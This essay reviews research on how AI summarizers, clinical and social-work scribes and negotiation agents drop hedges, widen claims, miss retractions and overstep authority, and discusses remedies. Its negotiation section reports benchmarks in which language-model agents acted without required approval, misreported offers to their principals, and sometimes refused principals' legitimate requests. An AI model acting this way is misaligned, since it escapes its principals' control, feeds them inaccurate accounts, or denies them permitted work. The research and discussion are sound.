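Even if an organization stores the recording and a verbatim transcript, most people will read only the summary, where hedges are easily lost. A person or model summarizing a passage picks out its subject, which in the worker's answer is a courier and a time. "I think" and "about" are not part of that subject, and they are so short that the summary doesn't look incomplete without them. Readers may even prefer this, because they want to know what happened or what to do, and "Courier left 10:30" looks like a better answer than a line with a qualification.

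Besides dropping the hedge, a summary can misstate a speaker's claim by widening it. "The courier leaves at about half past ten" keeps "about" but turns one morning's departure into a daily schedule. A summary can also report something the speaker withdrew, such as "He left at ten". A program that only checks whether the hedges were kept would miss both errors.

### Claims that grow wider

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. It classed a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, at either of two strengths, controlled blood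 sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, contained a generalized conclusion.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
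|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to generalize conclusions, and nearly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction didn't specify that changing a claim's scope counts as an inaccuracy.

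Human experts did much better. For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that specialists wrote for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. These summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles did, while the odds for the models' summaries were nearly five times higher. University press officers have a reason to make research sound exciting, so their summaries might have generalized more often.

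The coding was strict enough to count changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an overgeneralization, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. The widened claims often contained words such as "may" and "suggests", so a summary can look cautious and still claim too much. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), offers a partial explanation. Two leading models interpreted unquantified claims more broadly than scientists may intend them, so a model may widen a claim while reading the paper, before it starts summarizing.

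### Newer models and expressed certainty

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, but for changes in certainty, not scope. They asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. The results below are percentages of rewrites for the largest model they tested from each of three companies.

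| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain | Less certain | Radiology paraphrased: more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

All three companies have since released newer models. The percentages are also rough, because certainty is hard to judge. The 129 people who checked a sample of the rewrites agreed only weakly with one another, although GPT-5.4-mini matched their average opinion better than a typical member of the group did.

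Models were especially likely to strengthen hedged sentences. Four of the five smaller models in the main experiment strengthened between half and three quarters of the least certain scientific sentences. Shortening doesn't fully explain this, since the effect remained when the researchers compared rewrites of matched length. Nor did the models simply strengthen claims they already treated as true. Belem and colleagues suspect that models copy the confident style of science news, or that training on human preferences rewards decisive answers. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest the second explanation, but neither study tested it.

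When the smaller models summarized whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims that the researchers could match to the original. They strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. Nobody has yet checked this version of the test properly against human judgment.

A model can also make a source sound less sure than it was, as GPT-5.4 did when rewriting news. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines summaries that weaken, correct or avoid a claim in the source. Under its marking scheme, if a document reports that a study "proved" something false, a faithful summary has to report the claim just as firmly. A summarizer that adds "may" to a firm statement makes the same mistake as a court interpreter who adds "I think" to a witness's answer. If the claim seems doubtful, the model can add a note under its own name.

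Telling models to preserve certainty helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. The models then weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, so a developer who checked only average certainty would miss the remaining errors.

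Changing the temperature isn't a reliable fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0, which reduced overgeneralization in their tests. At that setting, a model always chooses the likeliest next word, and Belem and colleagues found that choosing words this way altered certainty more often.

### From written hedges to spoken ones

The percentages above come from papers and radiology reports, so they don't predict how often a model will drop a worker's "I think". Writers choose their hedges and usually revise them, while speakers hedge on the spot, sometimes only to be polite, and may hedge a claim several minutes after making it. Models probably still tend to drop spoken hedges, because a summarizer usually works from a transcript and so rewrites text in either case.

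*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of meeting assistants, supports this. A program asked three OpenAI models questions about 20 meeting transcripts and used each answer to identify which kinds of question the models handled badly. The largest group of the 1,049 poor answers it found, 27 percent, were overconfident paraphrases, and 17 percent gave quantities that the transcript didn't justify. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three, failed on 5 percent of the questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 15 percent. The program sought out hard questions, so ordinary users would presumably meet fewer failures. Informal design meetings caused about twice as many failures as parliamentary sessions, where people take orderly turns.

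Summaries of speech can also omit who made a claim. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, includes an error called viewpoint distortion, in which a narrator treats whatever people said as correct or as having happened. For example, "The courier left at about 10:30" keeps the worker's "about" but still presents the worker's claim as fact. "The worker thinks the courier left at about 10:30" avoids this error by showing the dispatcher that the time came from a person.

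### Notes of medical consultations

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. Some consultations were British recordings with actors as patients, some were American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the rest.

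Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that it considered important enough to review. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. They upheld 618 findings. Different searches often found the same error, so the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 separate errors. At least one of these errors appeared in 31 percent of the notes. Several groups of findings concern things that were tentative, undecided or withdrawn.

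| In the consultation | In the note | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician gives a working diagnosis | No diagnosis | 53 | 22 |
| The clinician plans a test | The test has been done | 32 | 11 |
| The clinician offers alternatives | Each is a prescription or order | 14 | 4 |
| The clinician takes back a treatment | The patient received it | 11 | 1 |

A note can thus omit a tentative diagnosis instead of making it sound too certain. One clinician told a patient, "I think your symptoms are suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The note recorded the advice that followed but not the diagnosis, so the next doctor would not know what the advice was for. All 53 findings of this kind came from one product, which suggests a fault in how it lays out its notes.

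The withdrawn treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The clinician proposed it, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but one note recorded "Thumb spica applied". Two of the three products made this mistake. A single consultation can't show how common such errors are, but this one shows that a scribe can miss a retraction even when it is immediate and explicit.

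Some notes recorded uncertain information from patients as definite. One patient recalled a blood-sugar result of about 7.7 percent, and the note gave it as 7.0. In another consultation, the answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, for which aspirin can be an urgent treatment.

However, Fox and colleagues didn't count how often notes kept a patient's "I think". The closest category was plans or possibilities written as done or definite, where the reviewing models upheld only 25 of 552 proposed errors, the lowest rate of any category. The models were told to reject a proposed error if they could defend doing so, and whether a note is too firm is nearly always arguable. With a more lenient instruction, one of the same models upheld 79 percent of a sample of proposed errors of all kinds, up from 9 percent.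 Anyone buying a scribe because of its low error rate should therefore ask what the reviewers were told to count as an error.

Doctors' corrections might show whether AI scribes' drafts sound too certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts from University of California clinics with the final notes. Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. The reworded passages went from no hedging to some in 4,803 sections, and from some to none in 3,135.

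This is weaker evidence that the drafts were too definite than it looks, because the clinicians' wording was also longer. Based on the average lengths in the study, hedging terms rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. The most common substitution, "likely" to "possibly", is better evidence because length can't explain it. Clinicians made that change 71 times. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the notes with what people had said in the consultation. A clinician who wrote "possibly" may have been restoring a doubt that the scribe had dropped, become less sure afterwards, or wanted legal protection.

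### Social work notes

Social workers in Britain use similar tools to record conversations with the people in their care. For a report published in February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Interviews can reveal kinds of error but not how often they occur, so they provide no figures to compare with the counts for medical scribes.

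CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use the tools and mentions official records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. It doesn't explain how the warnings got there, but a dropped qualification could have this effect. Suppose someone says, "Some days I think, what's the point, but no, I'd never do anything." A summary that keeps only the first half raises a false alarm, while one that keeps only the second half may hide something a social worker would want to ask about.

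The institute's Imogen Parker argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but also warns, in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. The reviewer is usually the social worker, who may face professional or legal trouble over an inaccurate note, as Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports. But a social worker who checks the note days later, from memory, can easily miss that a "maybe" was left out, because nothing on the page marks the omission.

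### A date that someone takes back

Retractions are hardest to summarize when they come long after the statement they cancel. Suppose a warehouse team is planning a stock count, and the manager says, "We could do it on the 14th, maybe." A few minutes later she has doubts, because the scanners may still be away for repair. The shift supervisor offers to book six agency workers for the 14th anyway. Ten minutes after her suggestion, while everyone is discussing the loading bay, the manager says, "Oh, and forget what I said about the count. Let's wait for the scanners."

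"Stock count on the 14th" would be a bad summary because it presents a suggestion as a decision, and the manager has withdrawn even the suggestion. "The team discussed holding the stock count on the 14th" is accurate but hardly better, because a reader could still put the date in a calendar.

A good summary would be: "The stock count has no date yet. The manager withdrew the 14th because the scanners may still be away. The supervisor had offered to book six agency workers for that day."

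A summary or note should report the speaker's final position, and mention the change if someone may have acted on the earlier version or if the reasons matter. Both conditions hold here, because the supervisor may already have called the agency and whoever chooses the next date needs to know about the scanners. If nobody had offered to do anything and the manager had simply misread her calendar, "Stock count: no date yet" would be enough.

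A summary may need to mention a changed date because the software has already shared the original one. If a meeting assistant sent a latecomer a summary after eight minutes, that person has read about the 14th and may have left before the manager withdrew it. The final summary then has to mention the withdrawn date, even if nobody in the room acted on it.

The manager's last remark doesn't contain the date, so a program that searches the transcript for "14th" won't find it. A program that summarizes a long meeting in separate pieces may see "forget what I said about the count" without what she said. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) contains a prompt that would help. It was written for answering questions about long conversations, and it makes the model list, in order, every turn that sets, updates or replaces a fact before it gives the current value. For the stock count,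 the list would be:

1. The manager suggests the 14th.
2. The manager doubts the 14th because of the scanners.
3. The supervisor offers to book six workers for the 14th.
4. The manager withdraws the 14th until the scanners are back.

The current value is "no date". Under the prompt, the model should also note anything that depended on a value that later changed, which here is the offer to book workers. It should treat a fact as current until something replaces it or it expires. If the meeting had ended after the second step, the right summary would have been "The manager suggested the 14th but isn't sure the scanners will be back."

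The prompt's rule that later statements replace earlier ones needs a limit when several people are talking. If the supervisor had ended the meeting with "So, the 14th, then", the summary should report a disagreement or a misunderstanding, because that remark would not have restored the manager's suggestion. The list therefore has to record who said each thing, and a summarizer should treat a statement as cancelled only if the person who made it, or someone with authority over the decision, cancels it.

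### Carrying certainty in few words

A short summary has room for doubt if the writer attaches it to the claim it qualifies. A general warning such as "Some times are approximate" takes up a line without showing the dispatcher which times to check. "Left about 10:30 (worker's estimate)" adds three words to "Left 10:30" and shows that the time is approximate and who estimated it.

| What the speaker said | Short version |
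|---|---|
| "I think he left at about half past ten." | Left about 10:30 (worker's estimate) |
| "We could do it on the 14th, maybe." | 14th suggested, not agreed |
| "I think I took two tablets." | Patient thinks two tablets |
| "Um, well, I think I need to get home." (refusing to stay late) | Needs to go home |

The summary drops "I think" from the last line because the speaker said it to be polite. If the summary kept every polite hedge, readers would soon stop noticing the hedges that matter.

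A summary should keep the speaker's own word when a decision depends on the exact degree of doubt. The clinicians who changed "likely" to "possibly" evidently thought the difference worth an edit, and a model that treats the two as synonyms could change how urgently the next doctor acts. In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, a radiology report offered a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause, though adding the word "possible" would have kept the doubt. When the exact degree of doubt doesn't matter, the summarizer can use the shortest wording, so "somewhere around, I don't know, half ten-ish" can become "about 10:30".

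The note should also record when something is missing. "Allergies: answer inaudible" is as short as an invented answer, and it prompts someone to ask again.

Each line should also link to the passage it came from, and a line about a change of mind should link to both the original statement and the withdrawal. A clinician or social worker can then check a doubtful line in seconds before signing. The note should still keep the speaker's hedge, because a reader who sees a plain "10:30" has no reason to click the link.

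Finally, a summarizer should work from the transcript rather than an earlier summary. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences, 20 percent sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40 percent after five. Short versions written by people can have the same problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, at least in some fields, a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A weekly report compiled from daily shift summaries could therefore turn "about 10:30" into "10:30" even if every daily summary had kept the "about".

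## Carrying offers and messages in a negotiation

An intermediary in a negotiation usually works for one side and passes its words to the other, so it may have to remove an "um" because the "um" is informative. A seller who learns that a buyer hesitated before refusing a price may use the hesitation to charge more, whereas a doctor who reads "Patient thinks two tablets" will use the doubt to help the patient. The intermediary still can't invent confidence, because that would breach the honesty toward the other party that Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution.

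### What a delay gives away

*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 156 people bargained over vouchers. Each buyer knew what a voucher was worth to them, from 0 to 100 units, but the seller did not. The seller named a price. If the buyer refused, the seller could name a second price, but both sides' gains then shrank by a fifth.

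Suppose the first price is 40. A buyer who values the voucher at 50 would gain 10 by accepting, and one who values it at 60 would gain 20. For a buyer with value *v* who faces a first price *p*₁ and expects a second price *p*₂, refusing pays only if

0.8(*v* − *p*₂) > *v* − *p*₁.

The first buyer should refuse if they expect a second price below 37.5, but the second buyer should refuse only if they expect one below 35. The second buyer gives up more by refusing, so their decision is harder and tends to take longer.

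The experimenters explain the delay with a standard model from psychology, in which people collect noisy evidence for and against an option until the total reaches one of two thresholds. The total at time *t* is μ*t* + *B*(*t*), where *B*(*t*) is random noise and μ rises with the buyer's value and falls with the price. If μ is close to zero, the total takes a long time to reach either threshold.

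Buyers took longer to refuse prices that would have earned them more, and sellers could exploit this. When a screen showed sellers how many seconds each refusal had taken, 57 of 66 tended to ask for more after slower refusals. They earned 14.1 units on average, compared with 11.6 when sellers couldn't see the times.

In the other experiment, sellers had to judge the timing themselves, from a message that appeared once the buyer had decided. They did not appear to use the timing in the first half. In the second half, when everyone had some practice, sellers charged slower buyers more, and buyers refused faster if they knew sellers could see the timing. Even then, the buyers' timing reflected how much they valued the voucher.

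These buyers clicked buttons, so the results apply to a spoken "um" only by analogy. The difference between the experiments still matters for an AI intermediary, because a note such as "[four-second pause]" points out a delay that a busy seller might otherwise miss. That works against the buyer, although the same note would be useful in a witness's transcript.

Delays lasting hours can also reveal information. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* found that buyers and sellers on eBay took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. The pattern was half as strong for rejections as for acceptances. Buyers were less likely to make a counteroffer after a seller's slow rejection.

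The timing of a reply can therefore reveal hesitation even after an agent has cleaned up the words. If an agent answers most proposals within a second but takes twenty minutes over one because it has to ask its principal, the other side may guess that this proposal came close to the principal's limit. The other side may also mistake a slow translation system's processing time for the speaker's hesitation. An agent can reduce both problems by replying at fixed times or by announcing when it will reply. Konovalov and Krajbich mention the second option for employers who don't want to show how much they want a candidate.

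### What tentative wording gives away

Tentative wording may do less harm than negotiators fear. Alice Lee, Malia Mason and Claire Malcomb ran four experiments comparing hedged and direct offers of the same amount, according to Columbia Business School. In one, participants imagined that they had advertised a baseball card collection for $600 and received an offer of $400. The odds that they would decline were 1.88 times as high for "I'll pay $400" as for "I was wondering if I could pay $400". In live negotiations, hedged offers again put fewer people off, and the agreed prices did not differ significantly between hedged and direct offers.

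However, these hedges expressed politeness rather than doubt. Someone who was "wondering" whether they could pay $400 presumably has the money, while someone who says "thirty-five, um, maybe" may not have decided. Politeness can also lead to worse offers. Jeong (2017) posed as a buyer and asked 775 people selling used iPhones on Craigslist for a 20 percent discount, in either a warm or a firm style. The firm messages drew more favourable counteroffers. An intermediary that adds courtesies to a brisk offer may therefore get its principal a worse price.

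Withdrawn numbers are probably riskier to pass on than hedges. *Tandem Anchoring* reports five studies of range offers, such as asking for $7,200 to $7,600 for a car. People who received such offers often used both ends of the range to estimate the other side's reservation price, the worst price that side would accept. In Columbia Business School's account of the research, Mason calls "backdown" ranges, which add a less ambitious figure to the one the negotiator wants, unwise. A buyer who says "forty thousand, no, thirty-five" hasn't offered a range, but a seller who hears both figures learns much the same thing, that the buyer might pay forty.

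### Messengers and agents

How much an intermediary may change depends on whether it is a messenger or an agent. A messenger delivers the principal's own statement. If the principal says "maybe thirty-five" and the messenger writes "We offer 35,000", the messenger has created an offer the principal never made. An agent makes its own statements for the principal, within the authority the principal has given it, so it can choose its words and what to leave unsaid.

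*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority includes both its explicit instructions and the implied authority to do whatever it reasonably understands the task to require. An agent who exceeds that authority is liable for the excess, so one who overspends by $50 may have to pay the $50.

The other side may still be able to hold the principal to the deal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an agent has ostensible authority if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to believe the agent had authority, and the other side reasonably relied on it.

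The table shows what each kind of intermediary could tell a seller after the principal has said "maybe thirty-five".

| Message to the seller | Messenger | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| "We could maybe do 35,000." | Yes | Yes, but it can choose not to mention the doubt |
| "Would you consider 35,000?" | Only if the principal approves the new wording | Yes, if its instructions allow it to raise a price |
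| "We offer 35,000." | No | Only with authority to commit the principal |
| "We can't go above 35,000." | No | Only if the principal has set that limit |

An agent can leave out its principal's doubt, because negotiators don't normally have to disclose their doubts to each other. But it can't assert a certainty or commitment that the principal lacks, because the seller may rely on what the agent says.

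The principal's hesitations still matter to the agent. "Go up to thirty-five, maybe" gives it less authority than "Go up to thirty-five". *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that AI agents receive their authority through ordinary language, which is ambiguous, whereas older software had precise permissions. If a speech recognizer removes the hesitation before the agent receives the instruction, the agent may treat the instruction as authority to commit its principal when it isn't. So the system should interpret the original instruction, including hesitations that it will never pass on to the other party.

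### When a withdrawal arrives in time

The UN convention on international sales of goods (CISG) governs many contracts between businesses in different countries. Under article 15, an offer takes effect when it reaches the other party. The person who made the offer can withdraw it, even an irrevocable one, if the withdrawal arrives before the offer or at the same time.

Article 2.1.3 of the Principles of International Commercial Contracts has the same rule. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute for private law, wrote the Principles for parties who choose them, and courts can also use them to interpret other law. Section 130 of the German Civil Code applies a similar rule to statements sent to someone who isn't present.

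A buyer who mailed an offer used to have days to withdraw it by telephone. An AI intermediary delivers messages almost instantly, so the time to remove a mistaken offer is before the intermediary sends it. After that, the buyer can only try to revoke it, which the CISG generally allows until the other party sends an acceptance, unless, for example, the offer promises to stay open. Under section 145 of the German Civil Code, an offer binds the person who made it unless they ruled that out. Even under the CISG, the buyer may be too late if the seller's software accepts within a second.

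These rules apply only if there is an offer to take back. Under article 14 of the CISG, a proposal is an offer only if it is sufficiently definite and shows that its maker intends to be bound if the other party accepts. "We could maybe do 35,000" hardly shows that intention, but "We offer 35,000" does, and it counts as an offer if the goods and quantity are also clear. An intermediary that deletes the hedge can therefore let the seller form a contract by accepting.

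### When the intermediary makes the mistake

Article 3.2.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles treats an error in expressing or transmitting a statement as a mistake by the person who sent it. A buyer whose messenger dropped "maybe" is therefore in the same position as one who typed the wrong figure. The buyer can escape the contract only if the mistake was serious and at least one of these conditions from UNIDROIT's article 3.2.2 holds:

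- The seller made the same mistake or caused it.
- The seller knew or ought to have known of the mistake, and leaving the buyer in error was contrary to fair dealing.
- The seller had not yet reasonably acted in reliance on the contract.

A buyer who was grossly negligent can't escape, and neither can one who took on the risk of the mistake.

Section 120 of the German Civil Code lets people cancel a statement if the person or "facilities" they used to send it conveyed it incorrectly, under the same conditions as if they had made the mistake themselves. They must cancel it without undue delay once they discover the error. They must usually compensate the other party for losses from relying on the statement, unless that party knew or should have known of the error.

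Jura Online, a German law course, explains that section 120 concerns messengers, who carry another person's statement. Its example of a speaker's own mistake is an Englishman in Germany who orders "Chips" and is surprised to get crisps. If he had asked for chips in English and a translation app had ordered "Chips", the error would have occurred in transmission, and section 120 would be the natural rule to apply.

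Both rules seem to cover AI messengers. Article 3.2.3 doesn't depend on who or what made the error, and section 120 mentions facilities as well as people. But courts have given little guidance, and UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, part of a database on the Principles, lists no cases under article 3.2.3. Its list of issues includes the sender's risk in using an unsafe method of transmission and the recipient's duty to tell the sender about an error. A buyer who knowingly uses a system that drops hedges might therefore have trouble escaping the result, and a seller who receives an implausible figure from a translation system should query it.

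The rules on transmission fit AI agents less well. If a company lets software choose a price and the software chooses a bad one, the software hasn't transmitted anyone's statement incorrectly. The company also can't make the software pay the $50 it overspent, because the software isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

A company that presents its software as able to make deals may have to honour those deals, even if they exceed a limit in its private instructions to the software. This reasoning is by analogy with ostensible authority, and courts may not apply the law of human agents to software in every respect. The company can reduce the risk by telling the other side that a person must approve any deal, which reveals nothing about the price it would accept.

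### Working through one proposal

Suppose the warehouse is buying shelving from a supplier abroad. The manager tells an AI intermediary what to send:

> "We could do forty thousand, no, thirty-five, um, maybe, if you deliver in March."

| Part of the sentence | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "forty thousand, no" | Leave it out | The manager withdrew the figure before the supplier heard it, and the supplier could take it as a price the warehouse can afford |
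| "thirty-five" | Pass it on as 35,000 | It is the manager's current figure |
| "um" | Leave it out | It isn't part of the proposal and may suggest that the price is near the limit |
| "could" and "maybe" | Keep the tentativeness | Without it, the proposal becomes an offer |
| "if you deliver in March" | Keep it attached to the price | Without it, the warehouse could owe 35,000 for shelving that arrives in June |

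A messenger and an agent can both word the offer so that the manager remains free to say no. A messenger could write, "We could maybe do 35,000 if you deliver in March," while an agent could write, "If you can deliver in March, would you consider 35,000? The manager would have to approve the final terms."

Some shorter versions would be subtly wrong. "We offer 35,000 for delivery in March" keeps the condition but makes the offer firm. "Maybe 35,000? We'd like delivery in March" keeps the doubt but turns the condition into a wish. "We had thought of 40,000, but 35,000 is more realistic" sounds friendly but reveals the figure the manager took back.

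If a live interpreting system has already said "forty thousand" to the supplier, it has to relay "no, thirty-five" as well. An interpreter that both sides have hired should follow whatever rule on self-corrections they agreed to beforehand, and it can't leave out "forty thousand" just to help the manager.

The manager's own agent should treat the forty with caution. It might be a slip, or it might be what the warehouse could pay if it had to. If the supplier asks for 38,000, the agent can't accept just because the manager once said forty, since the manager withdrew that figure. But the agent now has a good reason to ask the manager whether 38,000 is acceptable.

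An intermediary should check with the manager before sending anything in these situations:

- The message would commit the warehouse. "Maybe" could mean that the finance department hasn't approved the money.
- The speech recognizer isn't sure of a figure or a month.
- It isn't clear what the condition covers, for example whether the shelving must leave the supplier in March or arrive by then.
- The supplier accepts the price but changes the date. Under section 150 of the German code, an acceptance with changes is a refusal and a new offer, so there is no agreement yet for the agent to confirm.

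A specific question is best, such as "Do you want to offer 35,000 for March delivery, or just find out whether they would consider it?" An agent that already has permission to explore prices doesn't need to ask before every enquiry. Each question takes the manager's time, and the supplier may infer something from the delay.

### How language models negotiate for people

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) suggests that language models usually stay within a principal's limit but often reveal it. In its tests, 17 open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. Each model's instructions specified which terms it could accept alone, which needed the principal's approval and which it must never accept. The other side was a program with fixed bargaining rules. If a model revealed the principal's limit, the program offered exactly that and did not change its offer.

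Liu counted an episode as a faithful success if the model reached the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing anything confidential. The right outcome was sometimes to walk away. These are the percentages of episodes for five of the models:

| Model | Faithful success | Revealed the limit | Acted without a required approval | Agreed to terms worse than the limit |
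|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) | 75 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 50 | 33 | 4 | 5 |
| Granite-4.2-30B (IBM) | 40 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 38 | 18 | 13 | 3 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B (Nvidia) | 6 | 80 | 20 | 3 |

Granite hardly ever exceeded its authority but revealed the limit in almost half of its negotiations. Even Gemma, the best model, sometimes revealed it in tough-sounding messages. In a dispute with an internet provider that had offered a $140 credit, Gemma asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed "at or above $145", and the provider's program settled at $145.

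Liu used a normalized surplus, (*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*), to measure how much such remarks worsen a deal. Here *v* is the value of the deal to the principal, *r* is the limit and *v*\* is the best value a faithful agent could have obtained. A deal at the limit scores 0 and the best possible deal scores 1. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but when Liu added one sentence stating its limit, the average fell to zero. The same addition lowered the scores of two language models by about 0.3 in negotiations where they otherwise kept the limit secret and reached a deal with and without the added sentence.

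A real counterpart might not exploit the information so fully. As Liu notes, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. Revealing a limit could do more harm as models become better bargainers.

Some agents also acted on outdated instructions. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightened the limit on the third turn. Of the agreements that agents reached after such a change, 13 percent met only the old limit. This is like closing a deal at 38,000 after the manager has lowered the limit from 40,000 to 35,000.

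Agents also misreported offers to their own principals, sometimes asking them to approve an amount the other side hadn't offered. This happened in up to 27 percent of episodes for the smaller gpt-oss model and at most 7 percent for the others. A principal who says yes may then believe a deal is available when it isn't.

In 48 percent of the agreements, the agent committed at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, so a company that counts only how many deals its agent closes will miss these breaches. Users may not notice problems either. Liu cites a trial in which Anthropic's models traded on behalf of its employees, who didn't notice that the quality of the model affected the prices. Liu didn't test the leading commercial models, and ran the open ones with little or no reasoning before they replied, so the strongest agents now available may do better.

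An agent can also give away its principal's position without stating a number. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call this "posture". In their example, someone selling a car asks for $15,000 and tells the agent not to reveal that she would accept $12,000 or that she is eager to sell. The agent reveals the $12,000 when the buyer asks. It then agrees to $11,500, says it will check with the seller, and adds that it thinks "she's pretty motivated". That remark reveals her eagerness much more clearly than an audible "um" might have.

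Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks of this kind. Nine failed fewer than a fifth of the tests, but three failed more than half, mainly because they refused legitimate requests from their own principals. Instructions and training that reduced leaks tended to increase such refusals. A negotiating agent that is too secretive might therefore refuse to send the manager's "maybe thirty-five", even though the manager wants the supplier to hear it.

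Neither benchmark measures whether an agent keeps a condition such as "if you deliver in March" attached to a price. The medical scribes that turned a clinician's alternatives into orders suggest that a negotiating agent could make a similar mistake, but their notes don't show how often it would.

Telling an agent to be careful may not be enough. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and a checklist of duties made no significant difference. Code that blocked unapproved binding steps prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements, but it didn't read the messages, so it didn't stop disclosures. A developer could protect the manager's forty by dividing the work between two components. One would receive the full instruction, decide what the agent may accept and ask the manager about anything unclear. The other would write to the supplier and receive only the 35,000, the condition and the fact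 that the manager hasn't committed to the price, so it couldn't reveal the forty whatever the supplier asked.

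## Training a model to relay faithfully

A developer can keep a withdrawn price from reaching a supplier by splitting the work between two components, but neither can restore the word "about" once a speech recognizer or language model has dropped it. Preventing that loss requires changing what the model learns. Most current models learned to tidy speech without anyone deciding they should.

### How models learn to clean

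The clearest evidence concerns the transcripts used to train speech recognizers. In the experiments by Wagner and colleagues, whether a recognizer wrote hesitations depended largely on the share of its training transcripts that were verbatim. *End-to-End Speech Recognition and Disfluency Removal* (2020) used this effect deliberately, training recognizers on fluent transcripts to avoid needing a separate program to delete disfluencies.

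A recognizer that leaves out hesitations may still detect them. *UMAI* examined the internal states of Qwen3-ASR at 490 places where someone in a meeting said "uh" or "um" before another word. About two thirds of the way through the model's 28 layers, the filler ranked above the next word at 65 to 81 percent of these places, but by the last layer it did so at only 29 percent. The later layers evidently suppress fillers that the earlier ones detect. Clean transcripts in the training data would explain this, but the study didn't examine that data.

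The effect of edited text on language models is harder to show. *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones* (Teleki, Janjur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several families of models could delete the disfluencies from accurate Switchboard transcripts and change nothing else. The models handled false starts and self-corrections well but struggled with short items such as "uh" and "you know". The researchers suggest that these are too rare in written training text. If so, training on edited text teaches a model to write fluently but not to find every hesitation in someone else's speech.

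Larger models in the same family did this task better, but mostly still tended to delete too much or too little, as the smaller ones did. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini tended to delete too much. If a model turned the worker's answer into "He left at half past ten", it would correctly delete five words but wrongly delete three others ("I", "think" and "about"), so only 62.5 percent of its deletions would be right. Teleki and colleagues attribute these tendencies to training goals. That is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways, and all of them are now old.

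Human preferences probably add to the problem. Developers often ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements earned an average reward of 4.03, statements with strengthening words 0.82, and statements with weakening words −1.86. The human raters didn't favour strengthening words either, but they disliked weakening ones. Training on such rewards would push a model toward "He left at 10:30" rather than "He definitely left at 10:30", which fits how relays usually go wrong.

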